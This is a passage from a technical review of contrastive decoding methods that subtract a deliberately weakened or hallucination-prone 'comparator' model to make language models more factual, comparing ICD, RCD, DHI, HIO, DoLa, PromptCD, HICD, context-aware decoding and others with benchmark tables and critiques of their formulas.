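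Some evidence suggests that the comparator also learns to fabricate. Zhang and colleagues trained another comparator on 3,500 falsified biographies and added its preferences instead of subtracting them. The model then wrote a grammatical but entirely invented childhood for the Soviet military leader Vasily Chuikov, including an aptitude for mathematics and the nickname "Professor". When they subtracted the preferences as usual, the model corrected Chuikov's birth year from 1904 to 1900. This is only one example, but length alone wouldn't produce these results.

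### Are the learned errors too narrow?

Sheng et al. and Guo et al. both object that ICD's comparator learns only the kinds of error in its training set. A model trained to swap one highway for another may be no more likely than the target to repeat a popular myth about mirrors. If the target's errors are of a different kind, the subtraction would not penalize them and might penalize true statements.

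Sheng and colleagues add that the errors in existing datasets are too easy to recognize, but this is doubtful for HaluEval. When Li and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether answers from HaluEval's question-answering set contained hallucinations, it was right only 62.59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Induced errors also spread beyond the training set, to stored facts that resemble the new ones. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) taught a model that "Bergadena", an invented name that sounds like a city, is in Greece. The model then began to make mistakes about real cities such as Milan. Teaching it the same thing about "Loc_fcfb42" had no such effect, even with many new facts. This suggests that training a comparator on false statements about realistic names will corrupt facts outside the training examples, but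 mostly similar ones. Kaplan and colleagues were studying an unwanted side effect of fine-tuning and didn't test comparators.

Mixing several kinds of false text, the natural remedy for narrow training, did not help when Sheng and colleagues tried it. They trained ICD's comparator on HaluEval's question-answer, dialogue and summary sets together, 30,000 examples in all. MC1 was 41.73, lower than with any of the three sets alone and no better than the untrained base model. They attribute such results to overfitting, which is possible, but this result is also evidence against the idea that ICD needs more varied data. Both they and Guo and colleagues change the training objective instead.

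### RCD: training on worst-case inputs

RCD keeps ICD's false answers but makes the comparator learn them under harder conditions. Before a network processes a question, it turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. RCD shifts these numbers slightly, in whatever direction makes the false answer hardest to produce, and then trains the comparator to produce it anyway. In symbols, with x for the embedded question, y for the false answer, r for the shift and L for the loss:

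min over Δθ of the average of [ max over ‖r‖ ≤ ε of L(x + r, y; θ + Δθ) ]

The inner maximum looks for the worst shift no larger than ε, and the outer minimum trains the adapter to cope with it. Finding the exact worst case would take too long, so RCD estimates it in one step:

1. Compute g, the gradient of log p(y | x) with respect to the embeddings. This is the direction in which the false answer becomes more probable fastest.
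2. Move a distance ε the opposite way, so r = −ε g/‖g‖.
3. Update the adapter on the average of the two losses, ½[L(x, y) + L(x + r, y)].

The formula uses the same false answer y in both losses, so the shifted examples train the comparator to keep giving the same false answers when the question changes a little. That could well help with overfitting, because a comparator that fabricates only in response to the exact wording of its training questions is useless on other questions. Sheng and colleagues call these examples "hard negative samples" and say that they teach the comparator more diverse patterns of hallucination, but the formula doesn't train it to make a wider range of errors.

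The results below are for Llama-2-7B-Chat. TriviaQA and Natural Questions are sets of factual questions, and an answer counts as correct here only if it matches the reference exactly.

| Test | Greedy | ICD | RCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA MC1 | 37.62 | 46.32 | 50.06 |
| TruthfulQA MC2 | 54.60 | 69.08 | 74.35 |
| TruthfulQA MC3 | 28.12 | 41.25 | 47.98 |
| FACTOR News | 65.05 | 65.05 | 65.44 |
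| FACTOR Wiki | 56.96 | 57.66 | 59.17 |
| FACTOR Expert | 66.10 | 68.64 | 78.81 |
| TriviaQA | 46.50 | 50.88 | 51.17 |
| Natural Questions | 23.49 | 26.23 | 26.57 |

RCD scores highest on every line, and on TruthfulQA it keeps its lead with larger target models, reaching an MC1 of 53.49 at 13B and 54.71 at 70B. But its advantage over ICD varies widely, and on TriviaQA and Natural Questions it is about a third of a point. On FACTOR News, RCD's whole gain over greedy decoding is about four of 1,036 items.

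The most striking result, a 12.71-point rise on FACTOR Expert, comes from the smallest test, where it amounts to 30 of 236 items. Chance alone probably doesn't explain a rise that large, but the test is too small to measure the gain precisely, and the other two parts of FACTOR show no comparable gain.

The comparison also somewhat favors RCD, because Sheng and colleagues chose the best training set and the best ε separately for each test. With question-answer data, RCD's MC1 was 43.08, below ICD's 46.32. On TruthfulQA, they also subtracted the comparator with a weight of 1.6, whereas Zhang and colleagues used 1. The direction of the shift does seem to matter, since random shifts lowered MC1 to 38.31.

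### DHI: training on true sentences

Guo and colleagues train their question-answering comparator on true sentences in which the answer to the question is marked, without using any false answers. The comparator learns to write the rest of the sentence normally but not to supply the answer. With "The capital of Pennsylvania is Harrisburg", it would learn everything up to "Harrisburg" and then, ideally, fill the gap with a variety of plausible wrong cities instead of one that ChatGPT had picked.

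HaluEval's correct answers are mostly a few words long, and training collapsed when every token in the example was one to avoid. Guo and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o expand each answer into a full sentence, recorded where the answer began and how long it was, and removed unsuitable questions, such as those asking why something happened. That left 9,196 examples. The loss they print is

loss = −Σ log P(token), over all tokens + (1 − α) Σ log P(token), over answer tokens

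where α is a number between 0 and 1, unrelated to the contrast weights. The first sum is the ordinary training loss. The second is supposed to reverse it for the answer. But each answer token appears in both sums, and adding its two terms gives

−log P + (1 − α) log P = −α log P

The loss on answer tokens is still the ordinary loss, multiplied by α. At the best setting, α = 0.05, an answer token counts a twentieth as much as any other token, so the comparator learns the correct answer very slowly. The formula does not penalize the comparator for being right at any value of α between 0 and 1.

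The accompanying text does not match the formula. Guo and colleagues write that answer tokens receive a negative loss, that α = 0 means no penalty, and that larger values push the comparator further from the truth. In the formula, a larger α brings the comparator closer to the truth, and α = 1 is ordinary training. The collapse on short answers suggests that their code applied a penalty. A model can reduce a negative loss without limit by making the right answer less and less probable, whereas multiplying a loss by a small number only slows learning. Anyone reproducing DHI would have to decide which version to use.

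DHI also changes the attention mask, which determines which earlier words the model can use at each position. During training, the comparator can't use the answer at positions after it. Otherwise, the comparator would learn to continue sentences from a word that it was also learning to avoid.

On TruthfulQA, with Llama-2-7B-Chat as the target, DHI scores 41.9 on MC1, 72.6 on MC2 and 45.0 on MC3. Guo and colleagues report 40.5, 69.7 and 41.3 for ICD, which is lower than DHI on all three. But Zhang and colleagues' own MC1 for ICD was 46.32, more than four points above DHI's. Guo and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy, and the two papers' other scores for ICD agree closely. DHI therefore seems to do better than ICD on MC2 and MC3, but its standing on MC1 is unclear.

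The tests with different values of α are more informative than the comparison with ICD. At α = 0, neither version of the loss trains the comparator to give false answers. Under the formula, it learns only the words around the answer, and under the description, it is a standard language model. Yet subtracting it raised MC2 from 54.6 to 68.7, which is 14 of the 18 points DHI gains at its best setting. On MC1, subtracting it gave 1.9 of the 4.3 points. So most of the improvement on MC2 doesn't depend on teaching the comparator to fabricate. The lack of assistant training and the style of the sentences GPT-4o wrote may each explain some of it.

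DHI also did better than ICD on biographies, with a FActScore of 68.1, compared with 66.3 for ICD and 63.8 for greedy decoding. But for this test Guo and colleagues trained on 3,500 biographies that ChatGPT had falsified, as ICD does, so the result doesn't show that DHI works without false text.

### What the comparator has to get right

None of these training methods checks directly whether the comparator will correct the target. The condition for that is simple. Take one false token and one true token, and call the log-probability of the false one minus that of the true one the "gap". A positive gap means that the model prefers the false token. Under the general rule a log t − b log h, the true token ends up ahead when

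comparator's gap > (a/b) × target's gap

With equal weights, as in ICD's TruthfulQA runs, the comparator must favour the false token over the true one by more than the target model does. The probability it assigns to either token alone doesn't matter.

Sheng and colleagues present a case study using a question from Natural Questions about when the Rock and Roll Hall of Fame was built in Cleveland. The correct answer is 1995 and a common false one is 1986, so after "19" the choice is between "9" and "8". They report that RCD's comparator gives "8" a higher probability than the target does, and "9" a lower one. Subtracting the comparator's predictions from the target's therefore favours "9".

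The RCD paper's explanation of why ICD fails on this question contradicts RCD's formula. The paper says that ICD's comparator is less confident in "9", and that this leads to an excessive penalty on the correct token. But the formula subtracts λ log h, so a lower probability from the comparator means a smaller penalty. The paper also credits RCD's success to low confidence in "9".

ICD's comparator could still have been uncertain about "9" and failed for another reason. The example below shows how, using invented numbers and weighting both models equally.

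| Model | "8" (false) | "9" (true) | Ratio of "8" to "9" | Winner after subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 50% | 40% | 1.25 | – |
| Comparator A | 70% | 20% | 3.5 | "9" |
| Comparator B | 30% | 30% | 1.0 | "8" |

Both comparators assign "9" a lower probability than the target does. Comparator B fails because its probability for "8" has dropped even more. This could happen if training spread the comparator's probability over many other digits, so making a comparator generally uncertain is not enough.

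The condition also shows when a comparator does harm. Suppose the target gives the true token a probability of 60% and the false one 30%, while the comparator gives them 80% and 10%. Dividing the target's probabilities by the comparator's gives the true token a score of 0.75 and the false one a score of 3, so the subtraction turns a correct answer into a wrong one. A hallucinatory comparator can therefore cause errors on facts where it is still more accurate than the target, and there may be many such facts after fine-tuning on 10,000 unrelated falsehoods.

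### Training for the gap directly

*Alleviating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Hallucination-Induced Optimization* (HIO; Lyu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) derives a version of this condition for models that describe images. This version covers several false tokens at once, which matters because lowering the probability of one can lead the model to choose another. In the paper's illustration, a model should write "People" but prefers "Table". Contrasting it with a copy that is given a blurred image removes "Table", but the model then writes "Fork".

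They use the (1 + α), −α rule and require every false token to score below every true one. The derivation takes three steps:

1. The highest score among the false tokens must be lower than the lowest score among the true ones.
2. The highest false score is at least as high as the average false score, and the lowest true score is no higher than that of any particular true token. So the average false score must be lower than the score of whichever true token we pick.
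3. Writing out the scores and rearranging gives: the comparator's average gap > (1 + α)/α × the target's average gap.

The gaps are differences in logits, which equal differences in log-probability. As Lyu and colleagues acknowledge, the condition is necessary but not sufficient, because step 2 replaces the highest false score with an average. A comparator could exaggerate "Table" so much that the average meets the condition while "Fork" still scores higher than "People". With only one false and one true token, there is nothing to average, so the condition is also sufficient.

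To correct an error, the comparator's gap must be more than (1 + α)/α times the target's. That factor is 2 at α = 1, the setting Lyu and colleagues use, but in their prose they omit it and say only that the comparator's gap must exceed the target's. If the target prefers the false token by a ratio of 1.25, the comparator must prefer it by more than 1.25 squared, or about 1.56. A comparator with a ratio of 1.4 would meet the condition in the prose but leave the error in place.

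HIO's training objective aims at the gap itself. It adapts direct preference optimization, a common technique that shows a model a better and a worse response and trains it to favour the better one more than a frozen reference model does. HIO swaps the two, so the comparator learns to favour the hallucinated response:

loss = −log σ( β [ log p(false)/p_ref(false) − log p(true)/p_ref(true) ] )

The function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and β is a scale factor. The loss falls only if the false response becomes more likely relative to the true one. ICD's loss can fall while the true answer's probability hardly changes, if probability shifts from other tokens to the false answer.

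HIO makes two further additions that follow from the condition. It trains on several false alternatives for each true one, chosen from tokens to which the model gives high probability, so the comparator learns the errors that the target is likely to make. It also adds a term that rewards a wider gap in the logits, because the preference loss sometimes left the gap negative.

The data is also better suited to the purpose. Each pair consists of two nearly identical descriptions that differ in certain words or short phrases. A comparator trained on these pairs can't lower its loss much by learning that false text is longer, a shortcut that HaluEval's question-answer set allows.

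LLaVA-1.5 and similar models often mention objects that aren't in the photograph they are describing. In Lyu and colleagues' main test on 500 images, 50.0% of captions contained such objects under ordinary decoding, 48.6% with the blurred-image method and 41.4% with HIO. The captions still covered as many of the real objects. In a separate ablation, the reversed preference loss cut the rate from 33.4% to 18.6%, adding training on several alternatives lowered it to 14.2%, and adding the logit term lowered it to 11.2%. Most of the benefit came from training on the difference between a true and a false response, which is also the easiest part to apply to text. Lyu and colleagues tested HIO only on models that read images, where the image contains the correct answer and the comparator needs only to ignore it. A comparator for factual errors such as false dates lacks this advantage, because the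 target model may not have learned the right date.

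## Getting a hallucinatory comparator without training one

Training a comparator requires false text and some computing time. A developer can avoid both by weakening an existing model, for example by withholding a document from it or stopping its computation partway. Huang points out that how useful such a comparator is depends on what the weakening removed, which may include ordinary language skill as well as accuracy. The comparator must favour the false token more strongly than the target model does, and a model that is merely worse at everything won't reliably do that.

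### A smaller model

Contrastive decoding needs only a smaller model from the same family. Zhang and colleagues tried it as a baseline for ICD, subtracting Llama-2-7B-Chat from two larger chat models.

| Target | Comparator | MC1 | MC2 | MC3 | FActScore | Biographies written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B | None | 37.75 | 55.67 | 28.16 | 52.5 | 77.0% |
| 13B | 7B | 28.15 | 54.87 | 29.75 | 53.5 | 74.2% |
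| 70B | None | 37.70 | 58.99 | 29.79 | 64.4 | 50.5% |
| 70B | 7B | 33.66 | 59.97 | 33.07 | 60.3 | 62.2% |

The 13B model lost 9.6 points on MC1, or about 78 of TruthfulQA's 817 questions, probably because the 7B model is hardly more prone to misconceptions. The 7B model alone scores 37.62 on MC1, only 0.13 points below the 13B model. Contrastive decoding weights the two models equally, so a misconception that both favour to the same degree cancels out, and unrelated differences between the models determine the answer.

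The biographies are harder to compare because the comparator also changed how often the models declined to write one. With the comparator, the 70B model wrote more biographies and put more facts in each. Multiplying the averages gives roughly 18 supported facts per request, up from 14, and 12 unsupported ones, up from 8. The subtraction seems to have made the model write more without making it more accurate.

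A smaller model can in principle expose errors that become rarer as models grow, such as gaps in knowledge of obscure people, but it can't expose myths that models of every size have learned from the same text.

### A different prompt or an earlier version

Zhang and colleagues also used the 7B chat model as its own comparator, with a system prompt that told it to fabricate. MC1 rose from 37.62 to 37.87, a difference of two questions, while MC3 rose from 28.12 to 33.94. This kind of comparator can fail if the chat model follows the instruction only partly, or if it produces falsehoods that the target model would never have written.

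Using Llama-2-7B-Base, the model before its assistant training, as the comparator worked better, with an MC1 of 41.79. The base model scores 28.68 by itself, nine points below the chat model, so the two differ in truthfulness far more than the 7B and 13B chat models do.

However, subtracting the base model amplifies everything that assistant training changed, good or bad. If that training taught a model to agree with users who are wrong, the subtraction will make it agree with them more. It also amplifies caution. The base model wrote every biography Zhang and colleagues requested, while the chat model wrote 37.5% of them, so contrasting the two might raise FActScore partly by making the model decline more often.

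Bi, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *PromptCD*, replace the single misleading prompt with a pair. One copy of the model gets a prompt that encourages the wanted behaviour, and the other gets a prompt that discourages it. The score for a token is

log p(token | positive prompt) − γ log p(token | negative prompt)

The plausibility cutoff uses the probabilities under the positive prompt, and the program appends each chosen token to both copies' text.

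Their reason for subtracting, instead of just using the positive prompt, comes from a study of Llama-2-7B-Chat. They gave the model passages that contradicted its memory and told it to follow them. One passage said that the official language of France is English. The logit for "English" rose from 12.2 to 17.1 and the logit for "French" fell from 19.3 to 17.6, so the model still answered "French", by about half a point. Subtraction can close a gap that small if the negative prompt favours "French" strongly enough.

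Bi and colleagues tested factuality in four instruction-tuned models with seven or eight billion parameters. Each cell shows the score with ordinary decoding first and with PromptCD second.

| Model | MC1 | FActScore | Facts per biography |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 33.66 → 42.59 | 33.2 → 36.6 | 25.6 → 46.4 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 31.95 → 49.21 | 34.2 → 44.5 | 20.8 → 63.4 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 48.59 → 50.79 | 44.5 → 47.3 | 22.5 → 26.7 |
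| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 46.88 → 54.95 | 29.6 → 34.3 | 26.9 → 29.0 |

These gains are much larger than those Zhang and colleagues got from a misleading prompt, but the two studies aren't directly comparable. Their baseline scores for Llama-2-7B-Chat differ, especially on FActScore, where Zhang and colleagues measured 63.8 using a different judge model. The PromptCD factuality tests also didn't include a run with the positive prompt alone, so we can't tell how much of the gain comes from the subtraction. For Llama-3, the biographies tripled in length and were more accurate on average, but they contained about 35 false statements each instead of 14.

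The faithfulness tests do include prompts used without subtraction. On questions from Natural Questions with altered passages, Llama-3 gave the passage's answer 74.4% of the time with the better of two such prompts and 72.7% of the time with PromptCD. However, it answered from memory 41.4% of the time with that prompt and 6.6% of the time with PromptCD. With Mistral, PromptCD beat both prompts on both measures.

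A prompt is a better source of errors when the prompt itself misleads the model. *Exploring and Mitigating Fawning Hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Shangguan, Dong and colleagues, 2025) studies questions that come with a false claim, such as that swallowed watermelon seeds will sprout inside a person. The model first rewrites the prompt neutrally. The neutral version then serves as the target and the original as the comparator, under the (1 + α), −α rule. Any preference that the false claim created shows up as a difference between the two. But if the model favours the myth even with the neutral prompt, the subtraction has little to remove.

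### An earlier layer

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, then converts the final layer's internal state into logits. In 2023 Chuang and colleagues introduced DoLa (Decoding by Contrasting Layers), which also applies this conversion to earlier layers. Each layer then gives its own next-token probabilities, and one of the earlier layers becomes the comparator. The idea is that factual knowledge enters mostly in the later layers, so the tokens that gain probability between the earlier layer and the final one should be the factual ones.

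At each token, DoLa picks the layer whose probabilities differ most from those of the final layer. It measures the difference by the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log(Q/M)

Here P and Q are the two lists of probabilities and M is their average. The divergence is zero when the lists are identical and grows as they become more different. DoLa then scores each token that passes the cutoff by log P − log Q, where P comes from the final layer and Q from the chosen layer.

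The divergence measures how much a layer's predictions differ from the final layer's, but not whether the difference concerns factual accuracy. In the invented example below, the final layer gives a wrong answer for the capital of Pennsylvania a slightly higher probability than the right one.

| Next token | Final layer | Layer A | Layer B | After subtracting A | After subtracting B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
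| Philadelphia | 50% | 70% | 10% | 14% | 77% |
| Harrisburg | 40% | 10% | 80% | 77% | 8% |
| Pittsburgh | 10% | 20% | 10% | 10% | 15% |
| JSD from final layer | – | 0.065 | 0.107 | – | – |

Layer A fits DoLa's assumption, and subtracting it would correct the answer. But layer B has the larger divergence, so DoLa would select B and make the error worse. Layers like B may not be rare, since Ruscio and Thompson found many failures in which the right answer ranked first in the middle layers but not at the final one.

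DoLa's layer selection is only partly automatic, according to Sakai, Kertkeidkachorn and Shirai (2026) in *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models*. The developer first divides the layers into ranges, such as the lower and upper half of a 32-layer model, and uses labelled examples to decide which range DoLa may choose from.

DoLa has done best with models not trained as assistants. In tests by Sakai and colleagues, it raised LLaMA-7B's MC1 from 25.3 to 34.6. Zhang and colleagues found that it lowered Llama-2-7B-Chat's MC1 from 37.62 to 32.97 and its FActScore from 63.8 to 61.3, but raised its MC2 by six points. Bi and colleagues found that it raised MC1 by seven points for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and lowered it by eleven for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

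Sakai and colleagues keep DoLa's scoring but choose the layer by how it distributes attention over the earlier words. They tried three rules: choosing the layer whose attention differs most from the final layer's, is most widely spread, or is most concentrated. The table gives the TruthfulQA scores.

| Model | Score | Ordinary decoding | DoLa | Most different | Most spread | Most concentrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
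| LLaMA-7B | MC1 | 25.3 | 34.6 | 34.1 | 34.0 | 33.4 |
| LLaMA-7B | MC2 | 40.4 | 56.5 | 56.2 | 55.4 | 62.8 |
| LLaMA-7B | MC3 | 20.6 | 30.5 | 29.3 | 28.8 | 36.5 |
| LLaMA-13B | MC1 | 28.3 | 30.5 | 32.2 | 32.1 | 30.2 |
| LLaMA-13B | MC2 | 42.7 | 59.0 | 61.5 | 60.4 | 60.7 |
| LLaMA-13B | MC3 | 22.4 | 32.9 | 36.0 | 35.4 | 34.2 |
| LLaMA-33B | MC1 | 30.4 | 32.0 | 30.8 | 29.0 | 30.4 |
| LLaMA-33B | MC2 | 47.1 | 57.7 | 57.5 | 57.8 | 57.6 |
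| LLaMA-33B | MC3 | 24.6 | 33.0 | 33.1 | 33.3 | 32.8 |
| Mistral-7B | MC1 | 30.8 | 35.1 | 35.0 | 35.0 | 35.0 |
| Mistral-7B | MC2 | 48.0 | 56.3 | 56.4 | 56.3 | 56.3 |
| Mistral-7B | MC3 | 25.6 | 29.9 | 30.1 | 29.9 | 29.9 |

The improvement over DoLa is clear for MC2 and MC3 on the two smallest LLaMA models and close to zero elsewhere. For Mistral, choosing the layer with the most spread-out attention gave the same scores as choosing the one with the most concentrated attention, so the choice of layer within a range may not matter much. On LLaMA-7B, DoLa mostly picked the shallowest layer it was allowed to use.

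The problem may be using early layers at all. Yu, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *PruneCD* that the logits from DoLa's early layers tend to be flat. A perfectly flat comparator gives every token the same probability, so subtracting it changes nothing. They instead remove some of the model's layers and run the rest to the end, which produces more informative logits. Wang and colleagues describe other successors to DoLa that extrapolate the trend across layers beyond the last one or adjust decoding according to how much the layers differ.

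### Less reliable experts

DoLa depends on differences between the predictions of early and final layers, and in some models those differences are small. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. Some designs add shared experts that process every token. In *Knowledge Injection Exists in MoE?*, Fang, Tian and colleagues (2026) measured the divergence between early and final layers with and without shared experts. In models without them, the divergence started high and dropped sharply in the upper layers, which is the pattern DoLa relies on, but in models with shared experts it was low throughout.

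They therefore compare experts instead of layers. Their method, EAACD, works as follows:

1. It obtains next-token logits from each expert in the final layer and groups experts that make similar predictions.
2. It rates each group by the confidence of its experts, with a bonus for larger groups, and treats the top-rated group as reliable.
3. It hides the most heavily attended words of the prompt and runs the other groups again, which should make their errors worse.
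4. It subtracts the other groups' logits from the reliable group's and mixes the result with the target's own logits. The mix gives the contrast more weight when the target is less certain.

The reliable group acts as a truthful comparator, so EAACD resembles CDT more than ICD. The table gives accuracy for Qwen-MoE, which has shared experts. In HellaSwag, the model picks the most plausible continuation of a passage, and StrategyQA consists of yes-or-no questions that take several steps of reasoning.

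| Method | FACTOR News | FACTOR Wiki | HellaSwag | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 71.33 | 55.21 | 58.30 | 61.77 |
| Contrastive decoding | 62.26 | 51.07 | 56.10 | 49.83 |
| DoLa | 45.56 | 32.63 | 35.80 | 46.72 |
| EAACD | 75.87 | 58.45 | 77.50 | 62.29 |

DoLa made this model perform much worse. It also lowered accuracy on FACTOR News from 41.51 to 35.04 for LLaMA-MoE, which has no shared experts. A visible difference between layers is therefore not enough to make DoLa work.

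Fang and colleagues attribute the failures of earlier methods to comparators that are sometimes right, so they hide words from the less reliable experts. In their ablation, removing this step lowered accuracy on HellaSwag only from 77.50 to 77.10. Removing either confidence or group size from the ratings lowered it to about 58, the same as greedy decoding. Nearly all the gain on HellaSwag therefore depends on picking the right group of experts. If most experts confidently shared a falsehood, EAACD would pick their group and reinforce the falsehood.

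### Damaged attention

Each layer has several attention heads, which can draw on different earlier words. Some of them, called retrieval heads, find relevant information in the prompt and carry it to the position where the model is writing. *DeCoRe* (2024) switches these heads off to create a comparator that has trouble using the prompt. It strengthens the contrast when the model is more uncertain about the next token, as measured by the entropy of the next-token probabilities.

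The comparator mostly exposes failures to use the supplied context. *DeCoRe* reports only marginal gains on factual recall and suggests that retrieval heads mainly move information around in those tasks. This fits the method's design, because switching off the heads that read the prompt does not particularly push the model towards a false answer when it has to answer from memory. On TruthfulQA, a method that shifts the model's internal states in directions associated with truth could do better.

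Jiang and colleagues, in HICD, choose the heads for each task using questions with right and wrong answers. They first measure how sensitive the model's loss is to each head's output, once for the right answers (R) and once, on average, for the wrong ones (W). The score for a head is then

score = R − s(R − W) = (1 − s)R + sW

where s is a number they tune. The paper says the selection favours heads that contribute to right answers and suppresses those behind wrong ones. But the second form shows that any positive s does the opposite with W, giving a head a higher score the more it matters to wrong answers. Only a negative s would match the description.

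HICD spreads the selected heads' attention evenly instead of switching the heads off. At the tenth word, for example, each selected head gives a tenth of its attention to each of the ten positions so far. The comparator still receives all the text, but these heads no longer give more weight to the parts that matter. These are the results for LLaMA-7B. RACE is a reading test, and NQ-Swap asks questions about passages in which a false name has replaced the true answer.

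| Test | Greedy | DoLa | HICD |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 77.61 | 75.17 | 84.23 |
| RACE, high school | 43.39 | 44.62 | 46.68 |
| NQ-Swap | 56.25 | 56.14 | 69.61 |
| TruthfulQA MC1 | 23.62 | 31.95 | 25.45 |
| FACTOR Wiki | 58.55 | 61.96 | 60.58 |
| FACTOR News | 58.40 | 61.68 | 61.97 |

HICD works well when the answer depends on the text the model is given, but much less well when it depends on stored facts. In the latter case, Llama-2-7B's MC1 score even fell, from 28.51 to 23.99. The gains on context-based tasks also appear with the newer Llama-3-8B-Instruct, whose NQ-Swap score rose from 58.74 to 72.64. The factual consistency score of the same model's news summaries rose from 46.53 to 62.42, while their similarity to the reference summaries hardly changed.

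HICD involves no training, but each task needs its own labelled answers. To choose the heads for summarisation, Jiang and colleagues had GPT-4 write false summaries. SHICD (Jing and colleagues, 2026) also induces errors within the target model and, according to Huang, uses particular layers to do so.

### A missing document

The most direct way to get a comparator that doesn't use a document is to leave the document out of its prompt. In context-aware decoding (Shi et al., 2023), the target is the model given the document and the question, and the comparator is the same model given only the question. The method combines them with the (1 + α), −α rule, which raises the scores of tokens that the document made more likely.

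The comparator shows what the model would answer from memory. Subtracting it helps when an old memory overrides a newer document, but not when the document is wrong. Huang notes that if a passage contains a false date, that date may be the token whose probability drops most when the passage is removed. The contrast then makes the answer more faithful to the passage but less factual.

In *Two Views, Two Strengths*, Lee, Park and Lim (2026) measured both effects on six Qwen3, Llama and Mistral models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. On passages that contradict what the model has memorised, context-aware decoding raised the average score from 60.3 to 68.1. An answer is scored as correct on these tests if it repeats the passage's false statement, so the gain in faithfulness is also a rise in factual error. On ordinary, truthful passages, the average fell from 74.7 to 72.6, and doubling the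 contrast weight increased the loss to 7.7 points.

The method can do harm even when the model's memory and the passage agree. Suppose a passage names both the founder of a company and its current head, and the question asks for the founder. With the passage, the model gives the founder 70% and the current head 20%. Without it, the model gives the founder 80% and the current head 5%. At α = 1, the score is the square of the probability with the passage divided by the probability without it, which is 0.61 for the founder and 0.80 for the current head. The current head scores higher because the passage made that name more likely and the founder slightly less likely, and the contrast amplifies both changes.

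Leaving out the passage also means changing the instruction that refers to it. Lee and colleagues separate these two changes by using two comparators. One receives the opposite instruction, to ignore the passage and answer from memory, and the other receives the normal instruction with an unrelated passage. Swapping the passage lowered the log-probability of the model's own answers about 22 times as much as reversing the instruction did. But the effect of the instruction was more selective, shrinking by 59% when the passage agreed with the model's memory, compared with 31% for the effect of the passage.

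They therefore subtract the comparator with the opposite instruction at a weight of 1.0 and the one with the unrelated passage at 0.5. This gained 7.2 points on the contradictory passages, nearly as much as context-aware decoding, and 0.8 points on the ordinary ones. It turned 3.7% of the correct answers on ordinary passages into wrong ones, compared with 7.1% for context-aware decoding. This is still an improvement only if the developer wants the model to trust its documents, because neither comparator contains information about whether a passage is true.

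### Several weakened models at once

Withholding an input from the comparator can become less effective as an answer gets longer. *CRoPS*, published in January 2026, examines this in models that describe images. At first, the predictions of a comparator that doesn't receive the image differ strongly from the target's. But both models receive the description written so far, which contains more and more information about the image. Their predictions therefore converge, leaving less to subtract as invented objects become more common. In one example, two earlier methods began by accurately describing a snowy lake, then added a horse or a cow that wasn't there.

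CRoPS combines two comparators. The first runs without the most important parts of the image, and the second runs without any of the image or the most heavily attended words of the prompt and the description, so it can't recover the missing information from the text. The second keeps more words as the description gets longer, up to a limit. CRoPS improved scores on CHAIR, a test that counts invented objects in captions, by 20% and made consistent gains across six benchmarks and three families of models.

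Context-aware decoding probably has a similar weakness in long answers about documents, since its comparator also receives the text the target has already generated. CRoPS deals only with images, though, and hiding important words from a text model could damage its grammar as well as its knowledge.

### Choosing a comparator

All these methods need next-token scores for many candidate tokens, so none works with a service that returns only finished text. Users must also choose a contrast weight or similar setting for each method except DoLa's basic rule, where it is fixed. The table lists the remaining requirements.

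| What the comparator is | Further access | Preparation | Errors it can expose | Errors it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model | A second model with the same tokens | None | Those that become rarer with size | Myths common to all sizes |
| Same model, misleading prompt | None | Writing and testing prompts | Those a prompt can provoke | Those that occur under any prompt |
| Model before assistant training | The base version | None | Those that assistant training reduced | Those that assistant training introduced |
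| Earlier layer | Internal states | Labelled examples to choose a range of layers | False answers that lead early and then fade | False answers that gain in the late layers |
| Less reliable experts | Outputs of individual experts | Choosing how many words to hide | Those on which experts disagree | Those that most experts share |
| Damaged attention | Attention heads | Finding the heads, with labelled answers for HICD | Failures to use the context | Gaps or mistakes in stored knowledge |
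| Same model without the document | None | None | Memory overriding the document | Mistakes in the document |
| Image and text both reduced | Attention weights | Choosing how much to remove | Invented objects, including late in a description | Misreadings of what the image shows |

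## Adding a truthful comparator and covering several tasks

Subtracting a hallucinatory comparator helps only where the comparator exaggerates the target's errors. CDT also uses a truthful comparator, trained on true answers. A developer who has true answers could instead fine-tune the target on them and avoid running extra models. In the ICD experiments, however, this fine-tuning made the target much less accurate.

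### Fine-tuning the target on true text

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 3,500 factual biographies from Wikipedia and compared it with ICD.

| Model | Biographies written | Facts per biography | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Base | 100.0% | 28.6 | 23.6 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 37.5% | 45.7 | 63.8 |
| Chat model fine-tuned on true biographies | 99.5% | 29.5 | 28.7 |
| Chat model with ICD | 36.1% | 46.6 | 66.3 |

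After fine-tuning, the model wrote about almost everyone, including the many people it had declined to cover before. Multiplying the columns gives about 8 supported facts per request, down from 11, and 21 unsupported ones, up from 6. The model came to resemble the base version on all three measures, so the fine-tuning seems to have undone much of the assistant training.

FActScore leaves out refusals, so part of the drop comes from the model covering people it used to refuse to write about. If it had stayed 63.8% accurate on the people it already covered, an accuracy of about 7% on the others would bring the average to 28.7%. That is possible if the others are obscure enough. But the model also seems to have lost facts. The chat model correctly wrote that the Soviet commander Vasily Chuikov died in 1982, and the fine-tuned model wrote 1967.

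Yang and colleagues made a similar comparison with CDT's training data. Fine-tuning the target model on the true answers lowered its MC1 on TruthfulQA from 37.62 to 35.02. Direct preference optimization, which trained it to favour each true answer over a false one, gave 37.98. Training two comparators on the same data gave 50.74. Fine-tuning did less damage here than in the biographies, perhaps because a multiple-choice test doesn't let the model decline to answer.

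### Learning to answer without knowing

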